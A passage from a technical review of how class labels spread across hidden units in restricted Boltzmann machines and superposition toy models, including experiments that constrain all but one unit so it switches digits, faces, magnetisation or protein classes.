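| 11 | 0.25 | 62% |
| 101 | 0.08 | 54% |
| 1,001 | 0.025 | 51% |

All 101 features together determine the label exactly, but no small group of them predicts it nearly as well. Someone who knows half of them guesses right about 75% of the time, and someone who knows all but one is still wrong 4% of the time. Here the label consists entirely of the features, whereas the weak units in the second section were noisy copies of a label, so a modest number of them was often enough to predict it.

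Suppose that each feature is a patch of pixels that always have the same value, and that an RBM has one hidden unit for each patch. This hidden layer is perfectly disentangled with respect to the patches, yet the majority label is spread evenly over 101 units. A unit dedicated to the majority would need weights to every patch, and it would make the patches depend on one another in the images that the model generates. The patches are independent in the data, so adding such a unit would lower the likelihood. Training therefore actively favours spreading the label across the units.

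Flipping four or five features on the majority side is usually enough to reverse this label, because the sum of the 101 features is on average about 8 away from zero and each flip moves it by 2. Being sure of the label, however, requires reading nearly all of the features.

The sign of the magnetisation is a label of this kind, with the spins as features. Neighbouring spins tend to agree, so a grid of 4,096 spins behaves like a smaller number of independent ones. At β = 0.35, the highest temperature among the simulated magnets, a calculation for the Ising model gives the equivalent of about 260 independent spins and a correlation of about 0.05 between one spin and the label. At β = 0.5, that correlation is 0.91. The label is defined the same way at both temperatures, but one part of the grid gives more information about the rest at β = 0.5.

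The difference between bacterial and eukaryotic proteins is probably also spread across many features, though nobody has tested this on the protein model. Evolution has left small differences at many positions of the KH domain. If all 62 positions differed slightly and independently, a correlation of about 0.11 at each would be enough to produce the probe's AUC of about 0.9. The analogy with the majority label is incomplete, because a bacterium remains a bacterium whatever amino acid it has at any one position. The positions are only correlated with the label, so even all of them together may not determine it.

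### Three kinds of hidden layer

How a label built from many features appears in the hidden layer depends on what the units represent. Tubiana and colleagues distinguish three kinds of representation in restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs).

In a prototypical representation, about one hidden unit is strongly active for each example. That unit's weights look like a typical example, much like the centre of a cluster.

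In an intricate representation, every example weakly activates a large share of the hidden units. Examples differ slightly in their levels of activity across the whole layer. The units can be very informative together, but the weights of any single unit have no simple interpretation.

In a compositional representation, each example strongly activates many hidden units, though only a small fraction of the layer. Each unit's weights represent a part, such as a pen stroke, and different examples combine different parts.

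A calculation with two hidden units shows what separates these cases. Let the N visible units be +1 or −1 and the hidden units be real-valued. A share p of the weights is non-zero, with size W/√N and random signs. Summing over the visible layer and keeping the leading terms gives

log P(h₁, h₂) ≈ ½(pW² − 1)(h₁² + h₂²) − (pW⁴/12N)(h₁⁴ + h₂⁴) − (p²W⁴/2N)·h₁²h₂² + constant

if the hidden units have no thresholds and their weights don't overlap on average. The first term makes large values of h more probable when pW² is above 1. An active unit then pushes the visible units towards its pattern, and they push back hard enough to keep it active. Physicists call this a low effective temperature. The second term stops each unit from growing without limit.

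The last term makes it less probable that both units are large at once. It contains p² because only visible units connected to both hidden units contribute to it. Comparing it with the second term shows that the most probable states have both units active if p is below 1/3 and only one active if p is above 1/3. The exact threshold is unreliable because the expansion holds only for small h, but the comparison still shows why sparse weights (weights that are mostly zero) let several units be active together.

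### When a compositional layer forms

The full theory covers very large RBMs with random weights. Tubiana and Monasson (2017), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, found five conditions for the compositional regime:

- The weights are sparse, so p is small.
- The hidden units are nonlinear. In this case they are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero below a threshold and rise in proportion to their input above it.
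- The thresholds are high enough, in proportion to √p, to silence units that receive only weak, random input.
- The biases of the visible units keep a realistic share of the pixels on.
- The effective temperature is low, which requires W² to grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

The number of strongly active units is then proportional to 1/p, where p is the share of non-zero weights, so halving p roughly doubles the number of parts in each example.

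*Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (Cocco, Monasson and colleagues, 2017) explains how thresholds on hidden units reduce noise. A strongly active hidden unit sends each visible unit a signal of order 1. Each of the other M hidden units adds a random contribution of order 1/√N, and together these produce noise of order √(M/N). As the hidden layer grows, the noise overwhelms the signal, and the model enters a state called a spin glass, in which all the units are weakly and incoherently active. Thresholds remove the noise from weakly driven units by silencing them, which Gaussian hidden units cannot do.

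Real data gave similar results. Tubiana and Monasson trained an RBM with 400 ReLU hidden units on all ten MNIST digits. To count strongly active units without choosing an arbitrary cut-off, they used the participation ratio

L = (Σⱼ hⱼ³)² / Σⱼ hⱼ⁶

which equals K when K units are equally active and the rest are at zero. The cubes reduce the influence of weakly active units. On average, about 20 units were strongly active in each generated digit and about 240 were silent. The weights looked like pen strokes, and the share of non-zero weights fell during training from 1 to about 0.1, although nothing in the objective rewarded sparsity.

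Training doesn't always produce sparse weights by itself. Tubiana and colleagues studied lattice proteins, simplified proteins of 27 amino acids that fold into a cube of 3 by 3 by 3 sites. There are 103,406 possible folds, and a known formula gives the probability that a sequence takes each one. The researchers generated 36,000 sequences that fold into one chosen structure with a probability above 99.5%, and trained RBMs on them. Without a weight penalty, the weights were not sparse and the representation was intricate.

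Adding a penalty on the absolute values of the weights made the representation compositional. As the penalty increased, the likelihood of new sequences fell only mildly at first, then dropped abruptly past a certain point. Tubiana and colleagues conclude that many solutions fit the data about equally well, and that the penalty selects one that people can interpret. This conclusion agrees with the near-ties described in the previous section. They add that sparsity would reduce the likelihood much more for data that cluster around prototypes.

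The parts were physically meaningful. In a model with 100 hidden units, 49 focused on two sites of the protein, and in 47 of these the two sites were in contact in the folded structure. One unit responded to a pattern of electric charges across five sites. Holding that unit at a positive or a negative value during sampling produced sequences with the corresponding charges. These sequences still folded correctly, although about 40% of their amino acids differed from those of the closest natural sequence. A single unit can therefore control a label if the label is a local feature that has its own unit in the model.

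### What each regime predicts for a label

| Regime | A label that is one local part | A label that depends on the whole example |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical | spread over all the prototypes that have the part | in one unit per class if each class is a single cluster |
| Intricate | spread over most of the layer | spread over most of the layer |
| Compositional | in one or a few units | spread over many units, each weakly correlated with it |

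In the prototypical regime, a label may correlate only weakly with each unit, even though a single active unit is enough to identify it. If each of two equal classes has ten prototypes, each unit is active for 5% of the examples, all in the same class, and its correlation with the label is only 0.23. Holding a unit on would set the label, along with everything else about the example.

A label can be even harder to find in the compositional regime. For example, 400 units might each be active in 5% of the examples overall, with half of them active in 6% of bacterial and 4% of eukaryotic sequences, and the other half active at the opposite rates. Each unit then has a correlation of about 0.05 with the label in absolute value, and 400 independent units of that strength are enough to match the probe on real proteins, as the third section showed. This doesn't prove that the protein model was compositional,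 because an intricate layer could produce the same low correlations. Counting the strongly active units for each sequence would distinguish the two.

The digit model with 400 binary units had a tail of higher correlations. It may well have been compositional, since Tubiana and Monasson mention that binary hidden units give qualitatively the same results as ReLUs. Zeros and ones share few strokes, which would explain why some units correlated fairly strongly with the digit. Changing the digit would still mean replacing many of the strokes. In the model trained on all ten digits, this sometimes happened gradually during sampling, and the image passed through ambiguous shapes on the way.

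The number of hidden units also affects how widely a label is spread. Tubiana and colleagues trained models with 1 to 400 units under the same penalty. The model with one unit had weights across the whole sequence that closely resembled the leading principal component of the data, which separates the sequences into subfamilies. With more units, each unit focused on fewer sites, until the typical unit covered about two. Beyond about 100 units, the extra ones were mostly duplicates. Not counting duplicates, the number of strongly active units levelled off at about 12, which suggests that it reflects the data rather than the size of the model. A subfamily label would probably be concentrated in one unit of the smallest model and spread over many units of a larger one trained on the same data. A model with 5,000 hidden units may therefore spread a smile over more units than a small model would.

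### Attributes that occur together

Smiling raises the cheeks, so the two attributes usually appear together in photographs. Let u and s be +1 or −1 for smiling and raised cheeks, with a correlation of c = 0.8 between them. The sum (u + s)/√2 has variance 1.8, and the difference (u − s)/√2 has variance 0.2. A unit that stores the sum has a correlation of 0.95 with each attribute and predicts either one with 95% accuracy. The difference is needed only for the 10% of faces that have one attribute without the other.

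Training can easily leave out the difference between two correlated attributes. In the Gaussian RBM of the previous section, a pattern grows only if its variance in the data is above 1. If each attribute changes the pixels with a variance of 2 and the two are independent, both grow. With a correlation of 0.8, the pattern for their sum has a variance of 3.6 and grows quickly, while the pattern for their difference has a variance of 0.4 and disappears. One unit, or one pattern across many units, then represents both attributes. No readout can separate a smile from raised cheeks in this case, because the model hasn't learned the distinction.

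Most experiments on disentanglement have avoided this problem by using datasets in which all the factors vary independently. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (Träuble et al., 2020) is a large study that instead introduced correlations between pairs of factors into the training data, partly because correlated factors can lead to unfair decisions. For example, if a model stores a person's sex and a trait relevant to a loan in the same unit, a decision based on that trait will also depend on sex.

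Elhage and colleagues showed the merging step by step in very small networks. They created three pairs of features, where the two features in a pair were always on or off together but had independent values when on. The network had to store all six features in two hidden dimensions. When each pair was on less than about 5% of the time, the network kept all six separate. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one after another, until each pair was a single direction at a frequency of about 25%. At 50% and above, the solution matched that of principal component analysis.

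When these networks had enough room, training placed correlated features at right angles to one another so that they didn't interfere. When there was less room, it placed them side by side, and it merged them only when there wasn't enough room for that either.

With c = 0.8, a unit that stores only smiling also has a correlation of 0.8 with raised cheeks, so it can look like a unit that stores the sum of the two. A balanced sample, which contains equal numbers of faces with each combination of the attributes, distinguishes them. In that sample, the unit that stores only smiling has a correlation of 0 with raised cheeks, while the unit that stores the sum has a correlation of 0.71 with each attribute.

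### More features than units

The networks of Elhage and colleagues were built to study superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has hidden units. Their toy model takes a list x of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The model compresses the features into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs them:

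h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by its assigned importance.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden unit. The unit can store only the first feature, with the model always guessing the average for the second, or it can store both with opposite signs, as h = x₁ − x₂. In the second option, if only x₁ is on, h is positive, the output for x₁ is correct, and the ReLU turns the negative output for x₂ into zero, which is also correct. The reconstruction is wrong only when both features are on. This table gives the average error of each option when the shared unit uses no biases.

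| Share of the time each feature is on | Error with one feature stored | Error with both in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The options are equal when each feature is on about 57% of the time. Below that, superposition is better, and its advantage grows as the features become rarer. Without the ReLU, superposition would never help, because in a linear model the interference between the two features causes error even when only one is on. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of sudden switch between solutions both in a calculation and in trained models.

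Larger toy models showed unexpected regularity. With 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, the features formed small groups in regular shapes. To describe these, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature, which is the share of a hidden dimension that it gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension of its own has a dimensionality of 1. Two features in opposite directions have 1/2 each, three in a triangle 2/3, and five in a pentagon 2/5. The dimensionalities of trained models clustered around such fractions.

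Like the Gaussian RBM's hidden layer, these hidden layers can be rotated freely, so it makes little sense to ask what a single unit represents. Elhage and colleagues therefore also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes individual units matter. With ten features and five hidden units, every unit represented one feature when the features were on at least half the time. When the features were on 4% of the time or less, each had its own pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, so each unit belongs to four of them. If a unit adds up four independent features with equal weight, its correlation with each is 0.5. A histogram of one such feature's correlations with the units would have two units at 0.5 and three near zero, so a feature can be spread across several units that also represent other features.

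Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition also occurs in generative models and may be a major reason why disentanglement is difficult. In their toy models, though, superposition is useful for rare features, while common and important ones tend to get their own units. The sign of the magnetisation and the digit in the zeros-and-ones dataset each divide the examples roughly in half, so superposition is unlikely to be the main reason why RBMs spread them across many units. It could still matter indirectly if the label depends on many rare features that share units, such as particular ways of smiling.

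### What later work confirmed and revised

Three other groups replicated parts of the paper's results in comments published alongside it. One of them, at Redwood Research, found that the boundary between solutions looked quite different with other activation functions.

The regular fractions now have a theoretical explanation. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that, under certain constraints, every feature lies within a single eigenspace of the matrix WWᵀ. This means that the matrix only stretches the feature's direction by some factor λ, without turning it. The sum in the formula for dimensionality is then simply λ, so

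Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / λ

For a pentagon of directions with length 1, λ is 5/2, which gives the observed 2/5.

The shapes have turned out to be less general. Elhage and colleagues suspected that they were partly peculiar to their toy model, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, supports this. It reports that a model with a quadratic objective puts its features into one large block, whereas the ReLU model forms small shapes, and that correlated data can produce clusters and cycles. The survey also describes language models that represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. Describing each feature as a single direction therefore doesn't cover every case, although it isn't clear how common the exceptions are.

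Correlations also affect whether superposition makes a label hard to read. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes superposed features that a linear decoder can recover from those that need a nonlinear one. For example, if ten attributes vary along only three independent patterns, three units can hold all ten, and each attribute can be recovered as a weighted sum of the units. If the ten are independent, no linear decoder can recover them all from three units. A linear probe could therefore fail because the label is in nonlinear superposition, even though the model has learned it.

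Elhage and colleagues had also found that correlations influence which features share space. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measured the strength of this influence by training ten models in each setting, with 6 to 90 classes in 2 to 30 hidden dimensions, and checking whether the same pairs of classes had similar angles between them in different models. A score of 1 means that the pattern of angles is the same. The average was 0.17 to 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.25 to 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 when the correlation was global. Which features interfere with each other is therefore largely a matter of chance when they are uncorrelated, but mostly determined by the data when they are strongly correlated.

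### Telling the causes apart

A low or broad histogram of correlations could come from any of these causes, and one model may have several of them. Changing the model, the data or the measurement should affect the histogram differently depending on the cause.

| Cause of the spread | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The likelihood doesn't favour any arrangement | add a penalty that favours a few large weights | the label may gather in fewer units, at little cost in likelihood |
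| The label depends on many features | probe more and more features at a time | accuracy keeps rising until nearly all the features are included |
| Attributes occur together | measure correlations on a balanced sample | a unit for one attribute loses its correlation with the other, while a shared unit keeps both |
| The model has more features than units | widen the hidden layer | units respond to fewer unrelated features |

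Widening the layer is informative because it can have opposite effects. If features share units because the layer has too few, a wider layer lets them separate. For the lattice proteins, where the layer already had enough units, the extra ones mostly duplicated existing ones, which spreads a label across more units.

With a near-tie in the likelihood, the label should land in different units each time the same model is trained from different starting weights. Superposition can also change between runs, so different units alone don't show which is responsible. The angles between features help to separate the two, because rotating the hidden layer preserves the angles, while a different arrangement in superposition changes them. If the angles agree across runs but the units don't, rotation is the more likely explanation. Matching angles don't rule out superposition, though, because strongly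 correlated data can make superposed features settle at similar angles too.

Another test uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity with a few features from a large dictionary. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) applied one to toy models whose true features the researchers knew. For each feature, they recorded the highest correlation with any neuron and the highest with any unit of the autoencoder. The autoencoder's correlations were consistently higher, and the gap grew with model size because larger models represented more of the features. But for a majority label, even a perfect autoencoder would return the 101 features, and the best of them would still have a correlation of 0.08 with the label.

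The balanced sample is the easiest of these tests to run on the face model because it needs no new training. CelebA includes labels for high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth, so one could recompute each unit's correlation with smiling among faces that match on both labels. Units that lose most of their correlation were responding mainly to the attributes that come with a smile.

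## Forcing a label into one unit, and what it costs

If different arrangements of the hidden layer give nearly the same likelihood, a model with its label in one unit should fit the data about as well as an ordinary one. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues tested this with restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). They prevented most or all of the hidden units from carrying label information, measured the effect on the likelihood, and checked whether a unit left free could be used to switch the label.

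### Weights that don't respond to the label

A unit's input has zero correlation with the label exactly when its weights are orthogonal to the label direction q(1). The constraint on unit j is therefore

Σᵢ qᵢwᵢⱼ = 0

where qᵢ is the entry of q(1) for pixel i. The researchers calculate q(1) once, from labelled examples. During training they let each update change the weights as usual, then subtract whatever part of the result lies along q(1):

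wⱼ → wⱼ − (q·wⱼ / q·q) · q

Suppose q(1) is (2, 1, 0) on three pixels and an update gives a unit the weights w = (1, 1, 1). Then q·w is 3 and q·q is 5, so the projection subtracts 0.6 times (2, 1, 0) from w, which leaves (−0.2, 0.4, 1). Training takes about as long as it does for an ordinary RBM. JuliaHub's *AdvRBMs Julia package* provides the code.

As the second section showed, a linear probe can then do no better than a constant guess, however many units it combines. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from representations, proves this for any convex loss, not only the log-loss normally used to fit probes. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it too has the same average in both classes. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each example's score with its class average can't increase a convex loss. This replacement gives every example the same score, so a constant guess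 is at least as good as the probe.

This guarantee doesn't cover every use of a linear score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have equal class averages and still be informative as measured by AUC, which depends only on how the score ranks pairs of examples. For example, suppose a score is 0 for every unsmiling face, 1 for four out of five smiling faces, and −4 for the rest. Both classes average 0, so a probe fitted with log-loss gives the score no weight. Yet the AUC is 0.8, and classifying faces as smiling when their score is above 0.5 is correct 90% of the time.

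### The second-order constraint

A probe that also receives products of inputs can still find a label that a linear probe misses, as in the Gaussian example in the second section. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues therefore also tried requiring that the product of any two inputs be uncorrelated with the label. In terms of the weights this means

wⱼᵀ q(2) wₖ = 0 for every pair of constrained units j and k

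where q(2) has one entry for each pair of pixels, the covariance between the label and the product of those pixels. Together with the first-order constraint, this gives the inputs the same variances and covariances in both classes, and a probe that works with products of inputs can't beat guessing either.

Because the condition multiplies weights together, a simple projection can't enforce it. The researchers instead subtracted a penalty from the log-likelihood, equal to 100 times the sum of the squared left-hand sides, and got similar results with multipliers of 10 and 1,000. Estimating q(2) is also harder than estimating q(1). For the digits, q(2) has 784 by 784 entries, and only about 60 eigenvalues per digit stood out from sampling noise. For the magnets, q(2) is exactly zero because reversing every spin changes the label but leaves the product of any two spins unchanged, so the researchers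 used the q(2) that a weak external field would produce.

### Constraining every unit

Given the hidden states, the input to the pixels is their biases plus the sum of the weights of all hidden units that are on. If every hidden unit obeys the first-order constraint, that sum never has a component along q(1), so the hidden layer cannot directly push an image towards one class average or the other.

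The generated examples fell between the two classes. Faces from a model constrained on glasses had eyes that looked closed or darkened, and faces from a model constrained on smiling had slightly open mouths without quite smiling. The digit model produced blurred mixtures of 0 and 1. The protein model still generated sequences that AlphaFold predicted would fold correctly, with similarity scores above 0.7.

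The magnet model generated grids with no magnetisation at any temperature, but the heat capacity still peaked near the transition, so the model had kept much of the correlation between spins. With the second-order constraint, this peak also disappeared.

### Releasing one unit

For control over the label, the researchers constrained all hidden units except one, which they call the released unit. Only this unit can now move the total input to the pixels along q(1), and flipping it changes that component by its full amount at once. In the ordinary magnet model, the other units could push the spins back after a flip, but the constrained units have no direct push in that direction. (They may still have an indirect effect, because pixels respond nonlinearly to their inputs.)

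The magnets show how strong the released unit becomes. Its weights were nearly the same for every spin, with a common value w*, so it adds about w*·|Σvᵢ| to the log-probability of a grid. The complete model closely matched the Ising model, so the constrained units alone must represent roughly the Ising energy plus a penalty on magnetisation:

E(v) ≈ − Σ vᵢvⱼ + (w*/β) · |Σvᵢ|

In a magnetised grid, the four neighbours of a spin pull it towards the majority with an average strength of 4|m|, where m is the magnetisation per spin. The penalty exactly cancels this pull when w* = 4β|m|. The weights of the trained models agreed well with this formula. At β = 0.5, w* is 1.82, and a spin influenced only by the released unit would align with it 97% of the time.

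The researchers report successful flips in all four datasets:

- For faces, they trained one model for glasses and another for smiling. Each started from a real photograph, and after the flip the image changed to the other class while most of the face initially stayed the same. The published images are 3 sampling rounds apart for glasses and 5 for smiles.
- For digits, a chain that had been producing zeros switched to ones after a short transition, whereas the ordinary model's chains almost never switched.
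- For magnets, the flip reversed the magnetisation.
- For proteins, they ran the sampler for 1,024 rounds and flipped the unit halfway. The sequences changed class faster than their log-likelihood settled, which suggests that other features of the starting sequence survived the change of class for a while.

The evidence is strongest for digits, where the researchers evaluated the results with separate RBMs, each trained on only one digit. For faces, the study shows example images but doesn't report how often a flip succeeded or whether it changed other attributes, such as age or sex. For proteins, the researchers used a linear classifier. This is a lenient test, because the flip shifts sequences along the difference between the class averages, and a linear classifier is especially sensitive to such a shift. They also compared 10,000 generated sequences for each state of the unit with natural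 ones, and the generated sequences closely matched the natural sequences of the corresponding class at each position.

### The cost in likelihood

Calculating a likelihood requires the constant Z, which is intractable, so Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues estimated it by annealed importance sampling. This method starts from a simple distribution with a known constant and moves in small steps to the RBM's distribution. They skipped the face model to save computing time. The table shows how much the first-order constraint lowers the log-likelihood compared with an ordinary RBM. The losses per example are the published losses multiplied by the number of pixels, spins or protein positions.

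| Dataset | Loss with all units constrained | Loss with one unit released | Per example, all constrained | Per example, one released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 0 and 1 | 30% | 10% | 12.5 | 3.9 |
| Ising magnets, 64 × 64, β = 0.44 | 40% | about 0 | about 740 | about 0 |
| KH protein domain | 6% | 3% | 5.6 | 2.5 |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows because each is a share of the ordinary model's log-likelihood on that dataset. A pixel of a digit is usually easy to predict, and the ordinary model's log-likelihood is only about −0.05 per pixel. A position in the protein can hold any of 21 symbols, and the log-likelihood is about −1.4 per position. The protein model loses more per position (0.04) than the digit model loses per pixel (0.005), even though the percentage for the digits is higher.

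The losses per example are in natural-log units, so a loss of 3.9 means that the constrained model makes a typical digit about 50 times less probable. For a typical protein sequence, the factor is about 12. The loss of "about 0" for the magnets could still be large per example, because a loss of 0.005 per spin would barely show in figures with two decimals but would add up to about 20 over a grid of 4,096 spins.

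Releasing one unit recovered almost all of the loss for the magnets, about two thirds for the digits and roughly half for the proteins. The loss from constraining every unit depended on how much the label mattered. For the magnets, it was small at high temperatures, where the sign of the magnetisation gives little information about a grid, and grew as the temperature fell.

### Where the cost comes from

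Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues explain the losses with a simplified model they could solve, the Gaussian-Spin RBM. The visible units and all but one of the hidden units are Gaussian, and the remaining hidden unit is a spin h* = ±1 that represents the label. The model describes the data as two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, one for each value of h*. The spin's weights separate the clouds, and the Gaussian units describe how examples vary within a cloud.

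Suppose that each visible unit has a built-in variance of 1, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the data within a class along their principal components, from largest to smallest. Each component with a variance above 1 that a Gaussian unit represents adds

f(λ) = ½(λ − 1 − ln λ)

to the log-likelihood. The constraint removes the label direction from what the Gaussian units can represent. This replaces the variances λ with the variances λ⊥ of the data after projecting out q(1). By the Poincaré separation theorem, the two lists interlace:

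λ₁ ≥ λ₁⊥ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₂⊥ ≥ …

The variances interlace: each one stays the same or falls, but never below the next one in the original list. Since f increases with λ above 1, the likelihood cannot rise. Even if every variance drops to the next one down, the total loss is at most f(λ₁), the value of the strongest component.

The loss also depends on the angle between the label direction and the components. The table shows this for data whose variance within a class is 4 along one pattern, 2 along a second and 1 along all others.

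| Label direction | Largest variances left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| along a pattern with variance 1 | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| along the pattern with variance 2 | 4 and 1 | 0.15 |
| halfway between the patterns with variances 4 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 0.51 |
| along the pattern with variance 4 | 2 and 1 | 0.81 |

The constraint hurts the model when examples of the same class also differ along the label direction. Handwritten zeros vary in width, and a narrow zero looks more like a 1 than a wide zero does. An ordinary RBM can use several units to describe this variation. In the constrained model, only the released unit responds to that direction, and it has two states.

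The solution also predicts what the released unit learns. Let d be half the difference between the class averages, which points along q(1), and W the weights of the Gaussian units. The best weights for the spin are

w* = d − WWᵀd

Under the constraint, Wᵀd is zero and w* equals d. The unit therefore learns the difference between the two class averages. In the digit model, the released unit's weights did look like q(1).

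The simplified model assumes that the classes are balanced and well separated, and that h* always matches the label. Its absolute likelihoods aren't comparable to those of the binary models, but according to the researchers, the relative losses match fairly well.

### What the constrained units still contain

The constrained units still contain information about the label. For the digits, larger classifiers recovered almost all of the label's 1 bit of information from the inputs of linearly constrained units, although a linear probe could not recover any. Under the second-order constraint, simple classifiers failed too, and larger ones levelled off well below 1 bit. For the magnets, classifiers could still predict the sign of the magnetisation better than chance at low temperatures, even with the second-order constraint.

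Some of this is unavoidable, because the constraint removes only one direction out of 784. A 0 with that direction removed still differs from a 1 in many other ways, so a large network's success is weak evidence of what the hidden units learnt.

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues prove that the linear constraint removes all information about the label from the constrained inputs when the data follow a single multivariate Gaussian and the label depends on a weighted sum of the visible variables. In that case, each constrained input is uncorrelated with the sum, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent. The proof doesn't cover images of digits, which are far from Gaussian.

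The released unit encodes the average difference between the classes, so it pushes every face towards the same average smile whatever the pose, and the other units have to adapt the rest of the image. This difference also includes anything else that tends to accompany the label. If women smile more often than men in the photographs, q(1) contains some of the average difference between women and men, and flipping the unit may make a face look more feminine. Estimating q(1) from a sample in which women and men smile equally often would remove this part.

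The method also works only if the classes have different averages. *Learning to Disentangle Factors of Variation with Manifold Interaction* (Reed, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) uses a version of MNIST with black and white swapped in about half of the images. If the swap affects exactly half of the images of each digit, every digit averages to the same uniform grey. The label direction for telling digits apart is then zero, so the first-order constraint rules out nothing.

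### How many labels are enough

The labels enter only through q(1) and q(2), and the model itself trains on all the data, labelled or not. To see how few labels would do, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues estimated q(1) for the digits from small balanced samples and compared it with the full estimate. The overlap φ is the cosine of the angle between the two, and equals 1 when they point the same way. With n labelled examples per class it is approximately

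φ ≈ 1 / √(1 + T/(nδ²))

where δ is the distance between the class averages and T is the variance within the two classes, added up over all pixels. The more the classes overlap, the more labels the estimate needs.

The overlap, averaged over 100 random samples at each size, never fell below about 0.6. If that value belongs to the smallest sample, one example of each digit, then T/δ² is about 1.8, and the formula gives an overlap of 0.92 with ten examples per class and 0.99 with a hundred. For a weaker label, with T/δ² of 100, it gives 0.30 with ten examples per class, 0.71 with a hundred and 0.95 with a thousand.

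A poor estimate can let the constrained units encode some of the label. At an overlap of 0.9, about 44% of the length of the true direction lies outside the estimated one, and the constrained units can still use that part. In the experiment, the released unit still controlled the digit even with an extremely small labelled sample, but the images were noisier.

Separate RBMs trained on only the labelled zeros or only the labelled ones gave much worse results because they overfitted. The partly constrained RBM did not overfit, since it also learnt from the unlabelled images. The researchers report similar results for the proteins.

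### What a small loss says about the cause of the spread

If the hidden layer is purely Gaussian, the constrained model with one released unit fits exactly as well as the ordinary model. The products q·wⱼ form a list with one number per hidden unit, and some rotation of the layer turns any such list into one with a single non-zero entry. Rotating the layer doesn't change the probability of any image, as the fourth section showed.

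The same argument applies to the Gaussian-Spin model. Releasing a Gaussian unit as well as the spin would remove the loss, because the released unit could carry all of the Gaussian units' overlap with q(1). One could test this on the digits by releasing a second or third binary unit. If that removed most of the loss of 3.9, the loss would come mainly from variation within each class, and a few units would be enough to hold the label.

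A small loss in likelihood therefore shows that a model with the label in one unit can fit the data almost as well as an ordinary one. The magnets are the clearest example. Constraining every unit greatly reduced the likelihood, so the label mattered, but releasing one unit recovered almost all of the loss. Spreading the magnetisation over many units has little or no advantage for the likelihood, which supports the explanation that ordinary training hardly favours one arrangement over the other.

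The digits and proteins support it less clearly. The digit results favor the ordinary model by a substantial factor of 50 per image, so spreading the digit across units may be better, at least if the alternative is a single binary unit. For the proteins, only about half of the loss was recovered, as expected if bacterial and eukaryotic sequences differ in more than their average composition.

A released unit also doesn't have to become a switch. At high temperatures, where m is close to zero, the formula w* = 4β|m| gives a weight close to zero. The constraint keeps the label out of the other units, but the released unit encodes the label only if that improves the fit, which it wouldn't for a majority label over independent features, like the one in the previous section.

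These experiments can't show whether a shortage of units in the layer causes features to share them. They also lack likelihoods for faces, so it's unknown how much forcing the smile label into one unit lowers the likelihood.

### More classes, and proteins with a known score

With more than two classes, each class has its own direction, and these directions add up to zero. For the digits 0 to 3, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues therefore released three units, one each for 1, 2 and 3, and made each orthogonal to the directions of the other two digits. Switching on one of these units produced its digit, and switching off all three produced the digit 0.

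Boccato (2025), in *Manipulating specificity in biological sequences with representation learning*, instead used a single released unit with one state per class. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz co-supervised this master's thesis, so it extends the method more than it tests it independently. Boccato tried the unit on the WW domain, a small protein module that binds short proline-rich sequences, with binding preferences sorted into three classes. With 150 constrained units and one three-state unit, the rarest class got no state of its own. Boccato then repeated sequences that a separate RBM had classified, so that the classes made up about 50%, 33% and 17% of the data, and each class got its own state.

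Switching from class 1 to class 2 worked well, but after a switch from class 1 to class 3, the separate RBM placed the example sequence in class 2 most of the time. The constraint allows a unit to learn the classes but doesn't force it to, so a rare class may contribute too little to the likelihood for the unit to represent it.

Boccato also used the lattice proteins from the previous section, for which one can calculate the probability that a sequence folds correctly. He labeled each sequence by which of two opposite patterns of electric charge it has at six of its 27 positions. He trained RBMs with 150 binary hidden units, constraining all but one.

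Flipping the released unit changed mostly those six positions. On average, a sequence differed from its flipped version at 12.8 positions, while sequences from opposite classes differed at 24.6, so the flip preserved much of the original sequence. It also changed some positions outside the charge pattern. A linear classifier on the constrained units was right only 55% of the time, about the same as always guessing the more common class, but a small neural network with 16 hidden units predicted the class perfectly.

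The second-order constraint did more harm. Even a simplified version, based on only two eigenvectors of q(2), lowered the average probability of correct folding from 0.995 to 0.91 when applied to all but one unit. The median probability rose as Boccato released more units from the constraint. Although one released unit can represent the difference between two averages, it apparently can't represent the difference between two sets of correlations.

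### Groups of units that multiply

Reed and colleagues assign labels to groups of units rather than single ones. Their disentangling Boltzmann machine has, for example, one group for a person's identity and another for the pose of the head. Its energy contains products of three variables, one pixel and one unit from each group, so the effect of a pose unit on a pixel can depend on whose face it is. By contrast, the released unit of an RBM adds the same input to the pixels for every face.

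Dividing the units into separate groups was not enough to disentangle pose from identity. The table shows how much information about each the identity units contained after different kinds of training on Multi-PIE, a collection of face photographs with 15 labelled poses. The first number is a linear classifier's accuracy in identifying the pose. The second is the AUC for deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

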